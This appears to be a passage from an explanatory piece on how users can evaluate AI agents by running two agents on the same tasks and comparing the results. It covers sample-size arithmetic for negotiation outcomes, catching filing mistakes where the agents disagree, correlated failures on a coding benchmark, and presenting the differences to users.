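None of these checks reveals work that is merely worse than it could have been, such as the forty payments filed under "miscellaneous", because the result contains no errors. To notice this, the user can give the same task to a second agent and compare the results.

Using the same tasks for both agents also reduces the effect of luck. In the earlier example of two negotiators whose results differ by $2.50 a deal, a user needed about 250 deals with each. For identical goods, Anthropic's data imply that the gap between two agents' prices has a standard deviation of about $9. She would then need

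*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9² / 2.50² ≈ 102

pairs of deals. She can't sell the same bicycle twice, so for negotiations at least one of each pair has to be a simulation, as three of the four markets in Anthropic's experiment were. With documents and code, she can simply run both agents on copies.

Comparing two agents' work can find ordinary faults too. Suppose each agent puts 20 of 200 payments in the wrong file, and they make the same mistake on 12 of them. The agents then disagree about 16 payments. By checking those 16, or 8% of the ledger, the user finds 8 of the first agent's 20 mistakes (40%), but misses the 12 shared ones because the agents agree on them.

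Coding agents often fail at the same tasks. Of the 280 chains in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, 16% were completed by none of the ten agents on the first attempt, and another 16% were completed by all ten. If the agents had failed independently, the researchers would have expected fewer than one chain of either kind.

Seeing two results side by side may not be enough for users to choose the better one. Participants in Anthropic's staff market showed no clear preference for the stronger agent's bundle, but nobody had pointed out where the agents differed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, highlighting the differences helped people choose. A user comparing two versions of a ledger would probably do better with a list of the 16 disputed payments than with two full sets of files.
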